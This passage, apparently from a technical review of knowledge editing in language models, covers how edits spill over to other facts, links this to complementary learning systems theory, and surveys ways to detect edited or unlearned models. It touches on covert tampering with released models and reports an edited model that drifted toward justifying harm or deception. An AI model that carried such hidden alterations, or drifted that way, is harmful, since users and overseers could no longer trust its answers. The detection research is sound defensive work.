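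Small overlaps can still add up if many value changes share a direction. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measure the interference that an edited fact e receives from other edits. In terms of overlaps and value changes, their measure is

noiseₑ = Σ p(i, e) · p(j, e) · (δᵢ · δⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of edits i and j except i = j = e. If all the value changes are perpendicular, only the terms with i = j remain, and the noise grows much more slowly.

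On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit produced much smaller average overlaps than MEMIT, yet its success rate still declined as edits accumulated. The decline became steep once the noise passed a certain level, which fits the pattern of gradual and then sudden failure. Cao and colleagues conclude that lowering the overlap isn't enough.

Before each edit, DeltaEdit checks how far earlier edits have moved the output for the new key. If that shift exceeds a threshold that adjusts as editing proceeds, DeltaEdit restricts the new value change to directions perpendicular to the earlier changes. Cao and colleagues report that it edits more successfully and preserves general abilities better than existing methods.

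This remedy has limited capacity too. GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 value changes can be mutually perpendicular. DeltaEdit never blocks more than three quarters of the dimensions, because a new value change needs some unblocked dimensions to work. After about 1,200 edits in different directions, it can no longer keep new value changes perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

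### Editing a few sparse features

If spillover occurs because dense layers mix unrelated facts, changing a few sparse features should cause less of it. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with transcoders, networks related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The one for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features.

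SCAN first runs the prompt and estimates how much each active feature contributes to the old answer, directly or through later features. It discards the weaker contributors and keeps features that are active at the subject's last token. It then trains those features' output vectors until the model gives the new answer. The model's own weights don't change. SCAN adds the difference between the old and new feature outputs to the hidden states, but only if the features selected for the current prompt overlap enough with those stored for an edit.

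The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after 1,000 CounterFact edits. Locality here is the percentage of unrelated prompts on which the top answer stayed the same. GRACE and MELO also leave the original weights unchanged and apply a stored change only when the current hidden state is close to a saved hidden state.

| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
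| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| GRACE | 100 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

SCAN did better than the weight editors on every score, but the comparison isn't a clean test of sparse features. MEMIT's collapse is weak evidence about dense edits, since MEMIT did not collapse after 5,000 edits to a similar model when it protected earlier keys. The settings also allowed MEMIT much larger value changes than AlphaEdit (a cap of 4, compared with 0.75).

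The larger problem is the gate that decides when SCAN acts. When the gate is closed, the model is unchanged, so spillover is impossible. Liu, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the features at the subject's last token would correctly keep the gate closed on unrelated prompts. The rate was 93.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and 92.1 percent for Gemma-2 2B, almost identical to SCAN's locality scores of 93.0 and 92.0 percent. This suggests that the gate accounts for almost all of the locality, and that the answer usually changes when the gate opens by mistake.

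The experiment is better evidence about keys than about edits. It measured the overlap between two prompts' features as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either set. In Qwen3-8B, the features at the subject's last token had an average overlap of 0.59 between an edited prompt and its paraphrase, but only 0.16 between an edited prompt and an unrelated one. With all of the selected features, the averages were 0.26 and 0.30, so paraphrases and unrelated prompts were almost indistinguishable.

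Two prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, activated the same two features, which promote the names of languages in general. An edit to either feature could affect the model's answers about both men, and this spillover would come from the meaning the two prompts share.

Another approach is to change only a few neurons. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* to stop models from reproducing memorized text. Earlier methods set a neuron's activation to zero. Hakimi and colleagues argue that, because of superposition, this removes the neuron's contribution to every feature it serves, so they adjust its output vector instead. With at most five such changes per passage, 24 percent of 634 memorized passages in OLMo-7B remained recoverable. The change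 still applies whenever the neuron is active, and they found that the balance between suppressing memorized text and leaving other behavior unchanged varied by model.

### The cost of blocking all spread

A high locality score can mean little on its own. GRACE preserved 99.8 percent of unrelated answers but gave the new fact on only 1 percent of paraphrases. An edit that doesn't carry over to a rewording of its own sentence is unlikely to produce ripple effects.

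Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made 1,000 edits from RippleEdits to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. AlphaEdit succeeded on 96.7 percent of its edits but scored only 33.4 percent on locality. RLEdit scored 82.6 percent on locality but succeeded on only 6.9 percent of its edits. Of the thirteen methods tested, none with a locality score above 65 percent succeeded on more than 51 percent of its edits, so much of the apparent precision came from failing to make the edit.

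The same tension exists between producing ripple effects and avoiding spillover. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, AlphaEdit destroyed the most facts that should have stayed the same, but it also changed 66.8 percent of the facts that should have changed, compared with 58 to 60 percent for ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan related changes, did better than AlphaEdit on both measures, changing 68.2 percent of the facts that should have changed and destroying 54.5 percent of the others. An editing method can therefore make more of the right changes without destroying more of the other facts.

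Huang and colleagues propose Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which first lists facts that should follow from the edit and nearby facts that should stay the same. It then chooses all the new values together, penalizing each change according to its size. The penalty is heavier if the changed value's key is close to the key of one of the facts to preserve. If the planned values don't produce the intended answers, JNO doesn't make the edit.

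In Llama 3 8B, JNO averaged 68 percent both on RippleEdits queries about facts that should change and on those about facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit averaged 55 and 49 percent, respectively, although the researchers gave it the same lists. JNO's edits themselves succeeded slightly less often, 96.2 percent of the time instead of 99.2 percent.

Removing JNO's size penalty lowered its scores by 16 and 19 points on facts that should stay the same, but by less than 2 points on facts that should change. Much of the value change in this case was apparently unnecessary for the ripple effects and only added to the spillover. However, JNO gets its ripple effects by explicitly writing the related facts, from a list that a person or program has to supply, rather than by letting one edit spread.

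## What does complementary learning systems theory say about fast edits?

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) argues that a network whose weights serve many memories can't learn something new quickly without damaging the memories it already stores, and that the brain therefore has a second system for fast learning. An edit writes a fact into a language model's shared weights within seconds, so the theory suggests that it will affect other facts too.

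### Catastrophic interference

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. When it could answer them all, they trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones. They called this catastrophic interference. Researchers generally credit this work and a similar paper by Ratcliff with drawing attention to the problem (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*).

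Their second experiment gave a network a memory test that psychologists had given to people in 1959. The participants learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "banana" for "locomotive". The network had one group of input units for the first word and another for the list, connected through a hidden layer to output units for the answer. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it after learning the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second. It had enough capacity for both lists, since it could learn them when they were mixed together in training.

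In this setup, the first word acts like a fact's subject and the list like its relation. As the network learned new answers about a subject, it lost the old ones. This loss resembles the most common kind of spillover from edits. Takahashi and colleagues found that ROME mostly damaged other facts about the edited subject.

### A slow system and a fast one

McClelland and colleagues used this failure to explain a pattern in amnesia. Surgeons had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from a patient known as HM. He could barely form new memories of events and had lost those from shortly before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. In two experiments, damage to the hippocampus within a day of learning left rats performing at chance, while the same damage done later did much less harm. By then, the memories apparently depended on another part of the brain.

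In the theory, the neocortex learns slowly and represents similar things with overlapping patterns of activity. The hippocampus learns quickly and gives each experience a sparse pattern, in which few neurons are active, so even the patterns for similar experiences overlap little. It later reactivates these patterns, for example during sleep. Each reactivation changes the neocortex slightly, and because reactivations come between other experiences, the neocortex learns the new memory together with older ones. Machine-learning researchers use an equivalent method called replay, in which they mix old examples into training on new ones.

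There is also a statistical reason to learn slowly. Suppose a connection has to estimate the average of some quantity x, such as the product of two neurons' activity, from examples that vary. After each example, its weight w changes by

Δw = ε(x − w)

where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, the weight simply equals the latest example. A smaller ε makes it a running average. With independent examples, a rate of 0.1 eventually gives an estimate as precise as the plain average of 19 examples, and a rate of 0.01 gives one as precise as the average of 199.

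Giving every memory its own separate pattern would prevent interference, but French pointed out in 1991 that this sacrifices much of a network's ability to use what memories have in common. A network can apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows only if their patterns overlap. The theory therefore predicts interference even without superposition, because the patterns for related things should overlap however much room a network has.

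### The penguin simulation

To show the benefits and costs of overlap, McClelland and colleagues used a network Rumelhart designed. It had one input unit per concept and one for each of four relations: *isa*, *is*, *can* and *has*. Every concept passed through the same eight representation units before it was combined with the relation. Given "robin" and "can", for example, the network had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly".

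They trained the network 500 times on every fact about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, as well as broader concepts such as "animal". The two birds ended up with similar representations, which were closer to those of the fish than to those of the plants. This similarity let the network generalize from a single new fact. When they taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, it also gave the sparrow the other properties that the two original birds shared, which in model editing would count as correct ripple effects.

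The researchers then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. They compared two ways of doing this, with the same learning rate:

1. In focused learning, they presented only the facts about the penguin, over and over. The network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim, while answers about the other birds became much worse.
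2. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin to the full set of facts and continued training on everything. The network learned about the penguin more slowly but showed hardly any interference.

The damage occurred because all the concepts share the connections after the representation units. A change that makes "swim" more likely for a penguin also makes it more likely for anything represented similarly, such as a robin. Interleaving works because each presentation of the robin corrects that error, until the network learns a representation that distinguishes the penguin.

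### When new knowledge fits the old

A later experiment on rats challenged the idea that the neocortex always learns slowly. Tse and colleagues taught rats over several weeks where to find six flavours of food in an arena. The rats then learned two new flavours and places in a single session. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus within 48 hours, the rats remembered the new pairs as well as rats with an intact hippocampus.

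*Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) revised the theory to account for this. In its simulations, the same network learned about either a trout whose properties matched those of a known fish or a cardinal whose properties matched those of a known bird. Even without interleaving, it learned each new animal quickly and with very little interference. Learning about the penguin again took longer and caused far more interference.

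To explain the difference, they analysed a simpler network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function. One can break down everything such a network has to learn into independent dimensions, such as the one that separates birds from fish. Each has a strength s, which depends on how much of the variation in the data it accounts for. The amount the network has learned about a dimension by time t is

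a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a(0) − 1)

where a(0) is the amount it knew at the start and τ sets the time scale. Suppose s is 2. The network then needs 1.9τ to learn half of the dimension if it starts at 0.001, but only 0.27τ if it starts at 0.5. It learns a new fact quickly to the extent that the fact uses dimensions it already knows.

Most new facts fit only partly with what a network has already learned. The researchers added a sparrowhawk, which combined one property of the known sparrow with one of the known hawk and had one of its own. With focused learning, the network's squared error on the new bird soon fell from 9 to about 2.5, because the network could treat it as an average bird. When the researchers froze the second matrix, so that only the sparrowhawk's own input connections changed, the network could still learn this much, and it did so without interference. Learning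 the rest required changes to the second matrix, which all the items share. Those changes interfered badly with the other birds and slightly with the fish, but not with the plants.

Interleaving prevented most of the damage, but the network took as long to learn the new dimension as it would have from scratch. The results were almost the same when each round included only the three birds and an occasional fish, which reduced the number of presentations per round from 9 to 3.4. Learning was slower when the total stayed the same but the review was spread evenly over all eight old items.

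### Do contradictory facts cause more spillover?

Both papers predate ROME, so applying the theory to edits is an inference. A localized edit is like focused learning in the neocortex, since it writes one fact into weights that also encode many other facts. If the comparison holds, edits should do more damage when the new fact conflicts with what the model has already learned, and less when the editor interleaves old facts with the new one, uses sparse codes or puts the new fact in a separate store.

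Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models and GPT-J to test the effect of conflict between new and old facts. They first trained each model on 2,000 facts. After they trained GPT-2 small on 1,000 further facts that didn't contradict the first set, it got about 93 percent of the original 2,000 right. Its accuracy on the original facts stayed above 98 percent if they changed only neurons that earlier training had used little.

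In the other condition, the models learned 1,000 facts and then new versions that contradicted them. This severely damaged the models' recall of the 2,000 unrelated facts, whichever neurons the researchers changed. The researchers report that accuracy fell below 60 percent even when the new versions contradicted only 10 to 100 facts.

The contradictory facts took twice as many rounds of full fine-tuning to learn, which could explain part of the difference. But training length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the damage also appeared with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, when both kinds of fact had the same training settings. Some of the noncontradictory facts may also have been familiar from pretraining, which would make them easier to learn.

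But a new fact can contradict a stored one and still fit the general pattern of existing knowledge. Changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English contradicts a stored fact, but an English-speaking actress fits the pattern. The penguin was the reverse case, because it broke the pattern that birds fly without contradicting anything the network knew about penguins. The 2020 theory is about whether new information fits existing patterns, whereas Clemente and colleagues tested information that contradicts stored facts.

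The ring experiment by Nishi and colleagues comes closer to testing patterns, but its results are mixed. Two-place edits were highly destructive, but one-place edits, which also broke the order of the ring, did almost no harm. Corrections restored the order but still lowered accuracy on another ring.

Conflict might matter simply because it requires a larger value change δ. In ROME's formula, the whitened overlap p doesn't depend on the new object, so for a given subject and layer, a conflict can change the spillover in that layer only through δ. An edit probably needs a smaller δ if the model already gives the new object a fairly high probability. To separate this from any effect of fitting a learned pattern, one could edit the same subjects to two new objects that the model gives equally low probability, only one of which fits what the model has learned about similar subjects.

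### Does interleaving help?

We can calculate the effect of interleaving exactly for a single matrix. The earlier example had three facts with the keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). If gradient descent trains only on a new value for the first fact, the other two values move by 0.8δ and 0.9δ. If it instead cycles through all three facts in small steps, with the old values as targets for the other two, it settles close to the least-squares compromise, where the first value moves by (5/6)δ, the second by −(1/6)δ and the third by (1/3)δ.

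Multiplying these changes by 6/5 gives δ, −0.2δ and 0.4δ, the same effects as a ROME edit. ROME's correction for stored keys, C⁻¹, therefore does in one calculation what interleaving would do over many rounds. ROME then enlarges the update so that the edit succeeds completely. MEMIT doesn't enlarge the update, so it keeps the compromise between the new facts and the old ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, giving the old facts more weight preserved more of the model's first choices.

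Editors that protect the keys of earlier edits apply the same principle. In Liu, Liu and Li's long runs, editing eventually failed completely without this protection. These results support the theory's claim about interleaving, although the editors protect the outputs of particular layers and don't retrain the model on old text.

Ordinary replay retrains a model on old text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, call replay popular and effective but inefficient, because a model has to rehearse more and more material as it learns. It is also hard to choose the material for a model that has gone through several kinds of training. When the old data are gone, a network can rehearse examples it generates itself, an idea Robins proposed in 1995.

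The sparrowhawk simulation suggests that replaying closely related facts could achieve most of the benefit with much less computation. Huang and colleagues' JNO does something similar for edits by protecting a list of nearby facts. For an edit to the Louvre's location, the most useful facts would probably be its opening year and architect, which a random sample of Wikipedia text would rarely cover.

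### Separate stores

GRACE and WISE come closest to giving a language model its own hippocampus. GRACE keeps its edits outside the weights, in a list of saved hidden states. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, instead copy the second matrix of one late MLP layer, W, and make all edits to the copy, W′. A router then decides which matrix to use for each prompt by computing

‖(W′ − W)k‖

where k is the prompt's key. This is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output. Training pushes it up for edited prompts and down for unrelated text. The model uses the copy only if the result is larger than the smallest value recorded for any edited prompt.

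The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on zsRE after one edit and after 1,000 sequential edits, scored from 0 to 1. FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty for changing weights that matter for earlier knowledge.

| Method | Edited prompts, 1 → 1,000 | Paraphrases, 1 → 1,000 | Locality, 1 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-EWC | 0.96 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| ROME | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.00 |
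| GRACE | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Both separate stores preserved the unrelated answers, as the theory predicts. The difference between them fits French's point about overlap. GRACE's saved states are separate from one another, so it kept nearly all its edits but rarely applied them to paraphrases. WISE's copy has the same overlapping keys as the original matrix, so its edits carried over to paraphrases but interfered with one another. To limit this interference, Wang and colleagues divide the edits among several copies, let each group of edits change only a random share ρ of the weights, and then merge the copies. Any two groups have about ρ² of the weights in common, or 4 percent if ρ is 0.2.

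The perfect locality scores show that the router sent zsRE's unrelated questions to the original matrix. Those questions are easy to distinguish from the edits because they cover such a wide range of topics, so the scores are less impressive than they look. For a single rank-one edit, the router's measure would equal |p| times the length of δ, so it would filter out small spillover and let the largest through. A question about the Louvre's opening year has the same key at the museum's name as one about its location, so WISE would probably use the edited matrix for both.

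Neither method includes the second half of the theory, in which replay gradually moves new memories into the slow system. GRACE's list keeps growing, and WISE's edits stay in the copy.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues tested sparse codes by replacing the MLP in one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. At each token, the model retrieves a few slots whose keys best match the current hidden state and combines their values. Fine-tuning then changes only the values of slots that matter for the new text in particular. The score for slot i is

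score(i) = c(i) / Σc(j) · log( (B + 1) / (b(i) + 1) )

- c(i) is how often the current batch uses slot i, and the sum covers all slots.
- B is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b(i) is how many of them use slot i.

The second factor gives a low score to slots that ordinary text often uses. It plays much the same role as C⁻¹ in ROME.

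The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA quiz dataset, one at a time. Each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact, so this was a clear case of focused learning. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning and by 71 percent with LoRA, but by only 11 percent when they changed the 500 highest-scoring slots per batch. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well.

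These percentages come from methods trained with different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the others used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With SGD, one LoRA setting reduced the NaturalQuestions score only from 0.14 to 0.09, or about 36 percent, but it also learned fewer of the new facts. Lin and colleagues found that the sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the optimizer explains only part of the gap.

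Sparse access to the memory wasn't enough by itself to limit forgetting. Training every slot that a batch used made the model forget more, and choosing slots by frequency alone was also worse than using the full score. Some slots evidently help with general tasks such as predicting grammar, so changing them affects many kinds of text.

The slots also show how a sparse code can still generalize. For a typical fact, the same 100 to 500 slots were active for every paraphrase and for the test question, and training as few as 25 slots was enough for the model to answer some questions correctly. Without this overlap between wordings, training on statements would not help with questions. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to existing pretrained models and again reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' performance on mathematical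 word problems.

This is good evidence that sparse updates protect general abilities. It is weaker evidence about the spillover that edits usually cause, because neither NaturalQuestions nor the word problems test other facts about the same subjects.

### Where the comparison fails

The theory's contrast between fast and slow learning doesn't carry over well to edits. In a single matrix, gradient descent on one new fact reaches the same weights however small its steps are, so small steps protect old facts only if training on those facts is interleaved with them. ROME is extremely fast, but its correction for stored keys already accounts for a large sample of the layer's inputs.

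A more important difference is that ROME can't change the keys, because it edits one matrix and not the layers that produce them. Interleaved learning adjusted several sets of weights together, which gave the penguin and the sparrowhawk their own representations. With ROME's keys fixed, some edits must interfere if the layer has more keys than dimensions, even if the editor takes every old fact into account. MEMIT edits several layers but still has this problem, because it calculates the new values without trying to make the keys more distinct.

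The damage also affects different facts. Training on the penguin mainly changed what the network had learned about other birds, while a single ROME edit usually leaves similar subjects alone and damages other facts about the edited subject. Fine-tuning on a surprising text fits the simulation better, since a text about vermilion mostly affected answers about the colors of other things.

Finally, the hippocampus adds memories, while an edit is meant to replace a stored fact. People who learned the second list of word pairs could still recall much of the first. Clemente and colleagues point out that we know astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet but still remember that they once did. An editor that stored the new fact with a date wouldn't have to remove the old one, but the model would still need a way to select the fact that a question is about.

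## Can an edit be detected from what a model says or computes?

How easily someone can detect an edit depends on what they can observe. A person who uses a model through a website sees only its outputs, meaning the text it writes and sometimes the probabilities of the next token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also record its activations. In the best case, an inspector also has a trusted earlier copy, such as the developer's original release of a model that a stranger has altered and uploaded again, and can give both versions the same prompts. (Anyone who has the weights can also examine them directly, without running the model.)

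Spillover is the obvious sign of an edit to look for, but it is hard to recognize without a trusted copy of the original model. After the Louvre edit, GPT-2-medium answered that Obama was born in Rome. Unedited models of that size also make many factual mistakes, so this answer is evidence of a change only if the original model answers the same prompt differently.

### How many questions would an inspector need?

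Suppose an edit changes a share r of the answers to some large set of questions, and an inspector puts n randomly chosen questions to both versions of the model. The chance of missing every change is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one change, the inspector needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

The number of questions needed is 299 if the edit changes 1 percent of answers and 2,995 if it changes 0.1 percent. When the fraction of changed answers, r, is small, the number is close to 3/r.

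A single edit may change a far smaller share. Suppose it damages 20 facts about one subject in a model that knows ten million facts. An inspector asking about facts at random would need about 1.5 million questions to detect the edit. Detection is much easier if the inspector already suspects the right subject. If the edit changed half of that subject's other facts, five random questions about them would reveal a change about 97 percent of the time.

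These figures assume that the questions are independent and that each version always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even two runs of one model can answer the same question differently.

Comparing probabilities reveals a change much faster than comparing answers. After a ROME edit, the whitened overlap p between the edited key and another key is almost never exactly zero, so even one unrelated prompt should give slightly different next-token probabilities in the original and edited models. Compressing the model or fine-tuning it for a legitimate purpose would also shift these probabilities, so a trusted copy makes it easy to detect a change but harder to identify what changed.

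### Describing the change in words

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this work. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group prompts by topic and have both versions of the model respond to each prompt.
2. Show about 20 pairs of responses on one topic to a strong language model, which describes how the two versions differ.
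3. Give that description to a second language model, the judge, with one new response at a time. The judge doesn't know which version wrote the response, and scores how well it fits the description of the original.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits in a row, and to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the number of topics with a confirmed difference, averaged over three runs.

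| Prompts | Topics | Ten ROME edits | Harry Potter unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

The ten edits changed details such as the city where Abel Seyler died (to Tirana, the capital of Albania) and the year a missile entered service. Yet the edited model often drifted toward Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. Pope and colleagues connect this drift to edits such as the one that inserted Tirana. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A simpler test, which compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the personality statements, showed almost no change.

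This is good evidence that spillover can reveal ROME edits to someone who doesn't know which facts to check. But the individual differences were modest. Even with the confirmed descriptions, the judge would correctly rank a pair of responses, one from each version, about 63 to 71 percent of the time. The number of confirmed differences also depended on the judge. In one comparison, the main judge confirmed an average of 29 per set of prompts, while two other language models confirmed 14 and 17.

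The researchers didn't test one edit on its own, which would probably leave a fainter trace than ten in a row. A description that mentions Albania also doesn't identify the edited fact. It could help an inspector decide where to look, but few inspectors would go on to ask about Abel Seyler.

### Traces of unlearning

An inspector who has already learned what an altered model's responses look like can also detect a change without comparing two versions on each prompt. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this for unlearning. They removed hazardous knowledge from four models with two methods, NPO and RMU. NPO trains a model away from its original responses on the unwanted topic, while RMU pushes the hidden states for such text toward a fixed random vector. The classifier takes one response, converted to a vector, and predicts whether the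 original or the altered model wrote it.

After RMU, responses to unrelated exam questions looked fluent and normal, but the classifier could often still tell the versions apart. Chen, Pal and colleagues report accuracies of 54 percent for Zephyr-7B, 79 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 77 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 96 percent for Yi-34B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that RMU is easier to detect in larger models. The smallest and largest models fit this pattern, but accuracy was slightly lower for Qwen2.5-14B than for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and all four models come from different families. NPO was much easier to detect, with 99 to 100 percent accuracy even in Zephyr-7B. Activations from just before the model computes its next-token probabilities also revealed RMU, generally with over 90 percent accuracy.

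An inspector could do better by combining many responses, because these accuracies are for single ones. If errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 25 responses would raise accuracy from 79 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Starting from 54 percent, about 500 responses would be enough to reach 95 percent, if the small advantage over guessing is real.

The classifier had to learn from unrelated prompts as well as prompts about the removed topic. For Llama, a classifier trained only on the removed topic was 95 percent accurate on that topic but only 52 to 55 percent accurate on other prompts. Spillover from unlearning apparently has its own pattern and isn't just a weaker form of the change on the target topic. Classifiers trained on one model didn't always work on another, so an inspector would probably want an original copy of the same model to make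 altered versions and train a classifier on them.

The results are only indirect evidence about edits, since unlearning aims to change the responses to a whole topic and an edit aims to change one fact. They also show that a trace can exist even if nobody can describe it. The procedure of Pope and colleagues found little after the Harry Potter unlearning, but it could find only differences that a language model could put into words. A trained classifier has no such limit. (The two studies also used different unlearning methods, so part of the contrast may come from those.)

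Activations may also hold information that no longer appears in the outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that unlearning can suppress an answer in the final stage, where a model turns hidden states into words, while the hidden states keep the underlying knowledge. Something similar could happen after a ROME edit, because for any given prompt the edit doesn't change the hidden states before the edited layer. Any information they contain about the old answer therefore survives.

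### Checking one fact at a time

Other detectors test whether someone has altered what a model learned about a given item. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified, with up to 99 percent accuracy, examples that 258 unlearned models were supposed to have forgotten. Mou describes tests that use either the model's prediction error on each example or its gradients, and computing gradients requires access to the weights.

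In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether an answer comes from an edit or from the model's original training. They attempted 1,000 edits with each of four methods, in two models and on two datasets. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, and two that rely on a trained helper network, MEND and MALMEN.

The classifier uses the last-layer hidden state at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, taken just before the model answers a paraphrase of the edited prompt. It learns a set of simple decision rules from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that it flagged).

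| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

The first row is a control, with the classifier applied to the same two groups of facts in an unedited model. Scores near 50 show that the two groups didn't differ before the edits.

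ROME's edits are easy to detect mainly because the model becomes overconfident in them, which is directly visible in its next-token probabilities. A classifier that used only these probabilities still scored between 89 and 96 for ROME. The model also becomes overconfident in the edits on EVOKE.

MEND raises the model's confidence about as much as ROME does, but it also raises confidence in facts it wasn't supposed to change. This spillover makes edited and unedited facts harder to tell apart. On CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the classifier that used only probabilities flagged 96 percent of MEND's edits, but its precision was just 64 percent. If the test set had equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier must also have flagged about 55 percent of the unedited ones.

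MALMEN leaves a subtle trace for a different reason. It raises the new object's probability only slightly. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the helper-network methods leave subtler signs because they mainly change the last few layers, while ROME and MEMIT change middle layers. That is plausible, but the methods differ in other ways too. ROME and MEND made each edit separately, starting from the original model, while MEMIT and MALMEN made all 1,000 together.

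A detector could do better than these low scores. For MEND's CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, using only the probabilities raised the score from 53.6 to 73.0. With just 126 training examples, the classifier probably picked up accidental patterns among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

However, the researchers tested only edits that made the new object the model's top answer on the paraphrase. This leaves out weaker edits, which are probably harder to detect but are also less misleading.

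An inspector who doesn't know any of a model's edited facts can still train the classifier by editing another version of the same model. When the researchers trained it on edits to GPT-2 XL and tested it on an instruction-tuned version, the score for ROME's zsRE edits was 95, almost the same as before. The classifier also worked reasonably well for ROME and MEMIT when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. For MALMEN, training on zsRE and testing on CounterFact gave scores of only 26 and 7.

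All of these tests assume the inspector knows which editing method to look for. Detecting fine-tuning edits and determining whether a model has been edited at all remain for future research.

### When almost every fact is unedited

High accuracy on a balanced test doesn't make such a detector reliable in a search through everything a model knows. Suppose a model has a million facts and someone has edited 1,000 of them. A detector flags 99 percent of the edited facts and, by mistake, 1 percent of the others:

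- edited facts flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- unedited facts flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- share of flags that are right: 990 / 10,980 = 9 percent

About ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. If someone has edited only one fact, the inspector would have to check about 10,000 flags to find it. The assumed error rates are slightly lower than those of the best classifier in the table, for ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE. That classifier found 97.4 percent of the edits and, in a balanced test set, would have flagged about 1.4 percent of the unedited facts.

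If the flagged facts are retested with a new paraphrase, the errors are unlikely to be independent of those in the first test, because a model may be just as confident about a famous true fact as about an edited one, however the question is phrased. If the errors were independent, a second test with the same error rates would leave 980 edited facts and 100 unedited ones, so 91 percent of the remaining flags would be right.

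It is easier to tell that a model has been edited than to tell which facts the edits affect. With no edits, the detector would flag about 10,000 facts, give or take 100 if its errors are independent. With 1,000 edits, it would flag 10,980, far outside that range. However, the inspector has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, an unedited model would produce about 11,000 flags. With a trusted copy of the model, the inspector could avoid this problem by running the detector on both versions and comparing the totals.

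### Reading a change from activations

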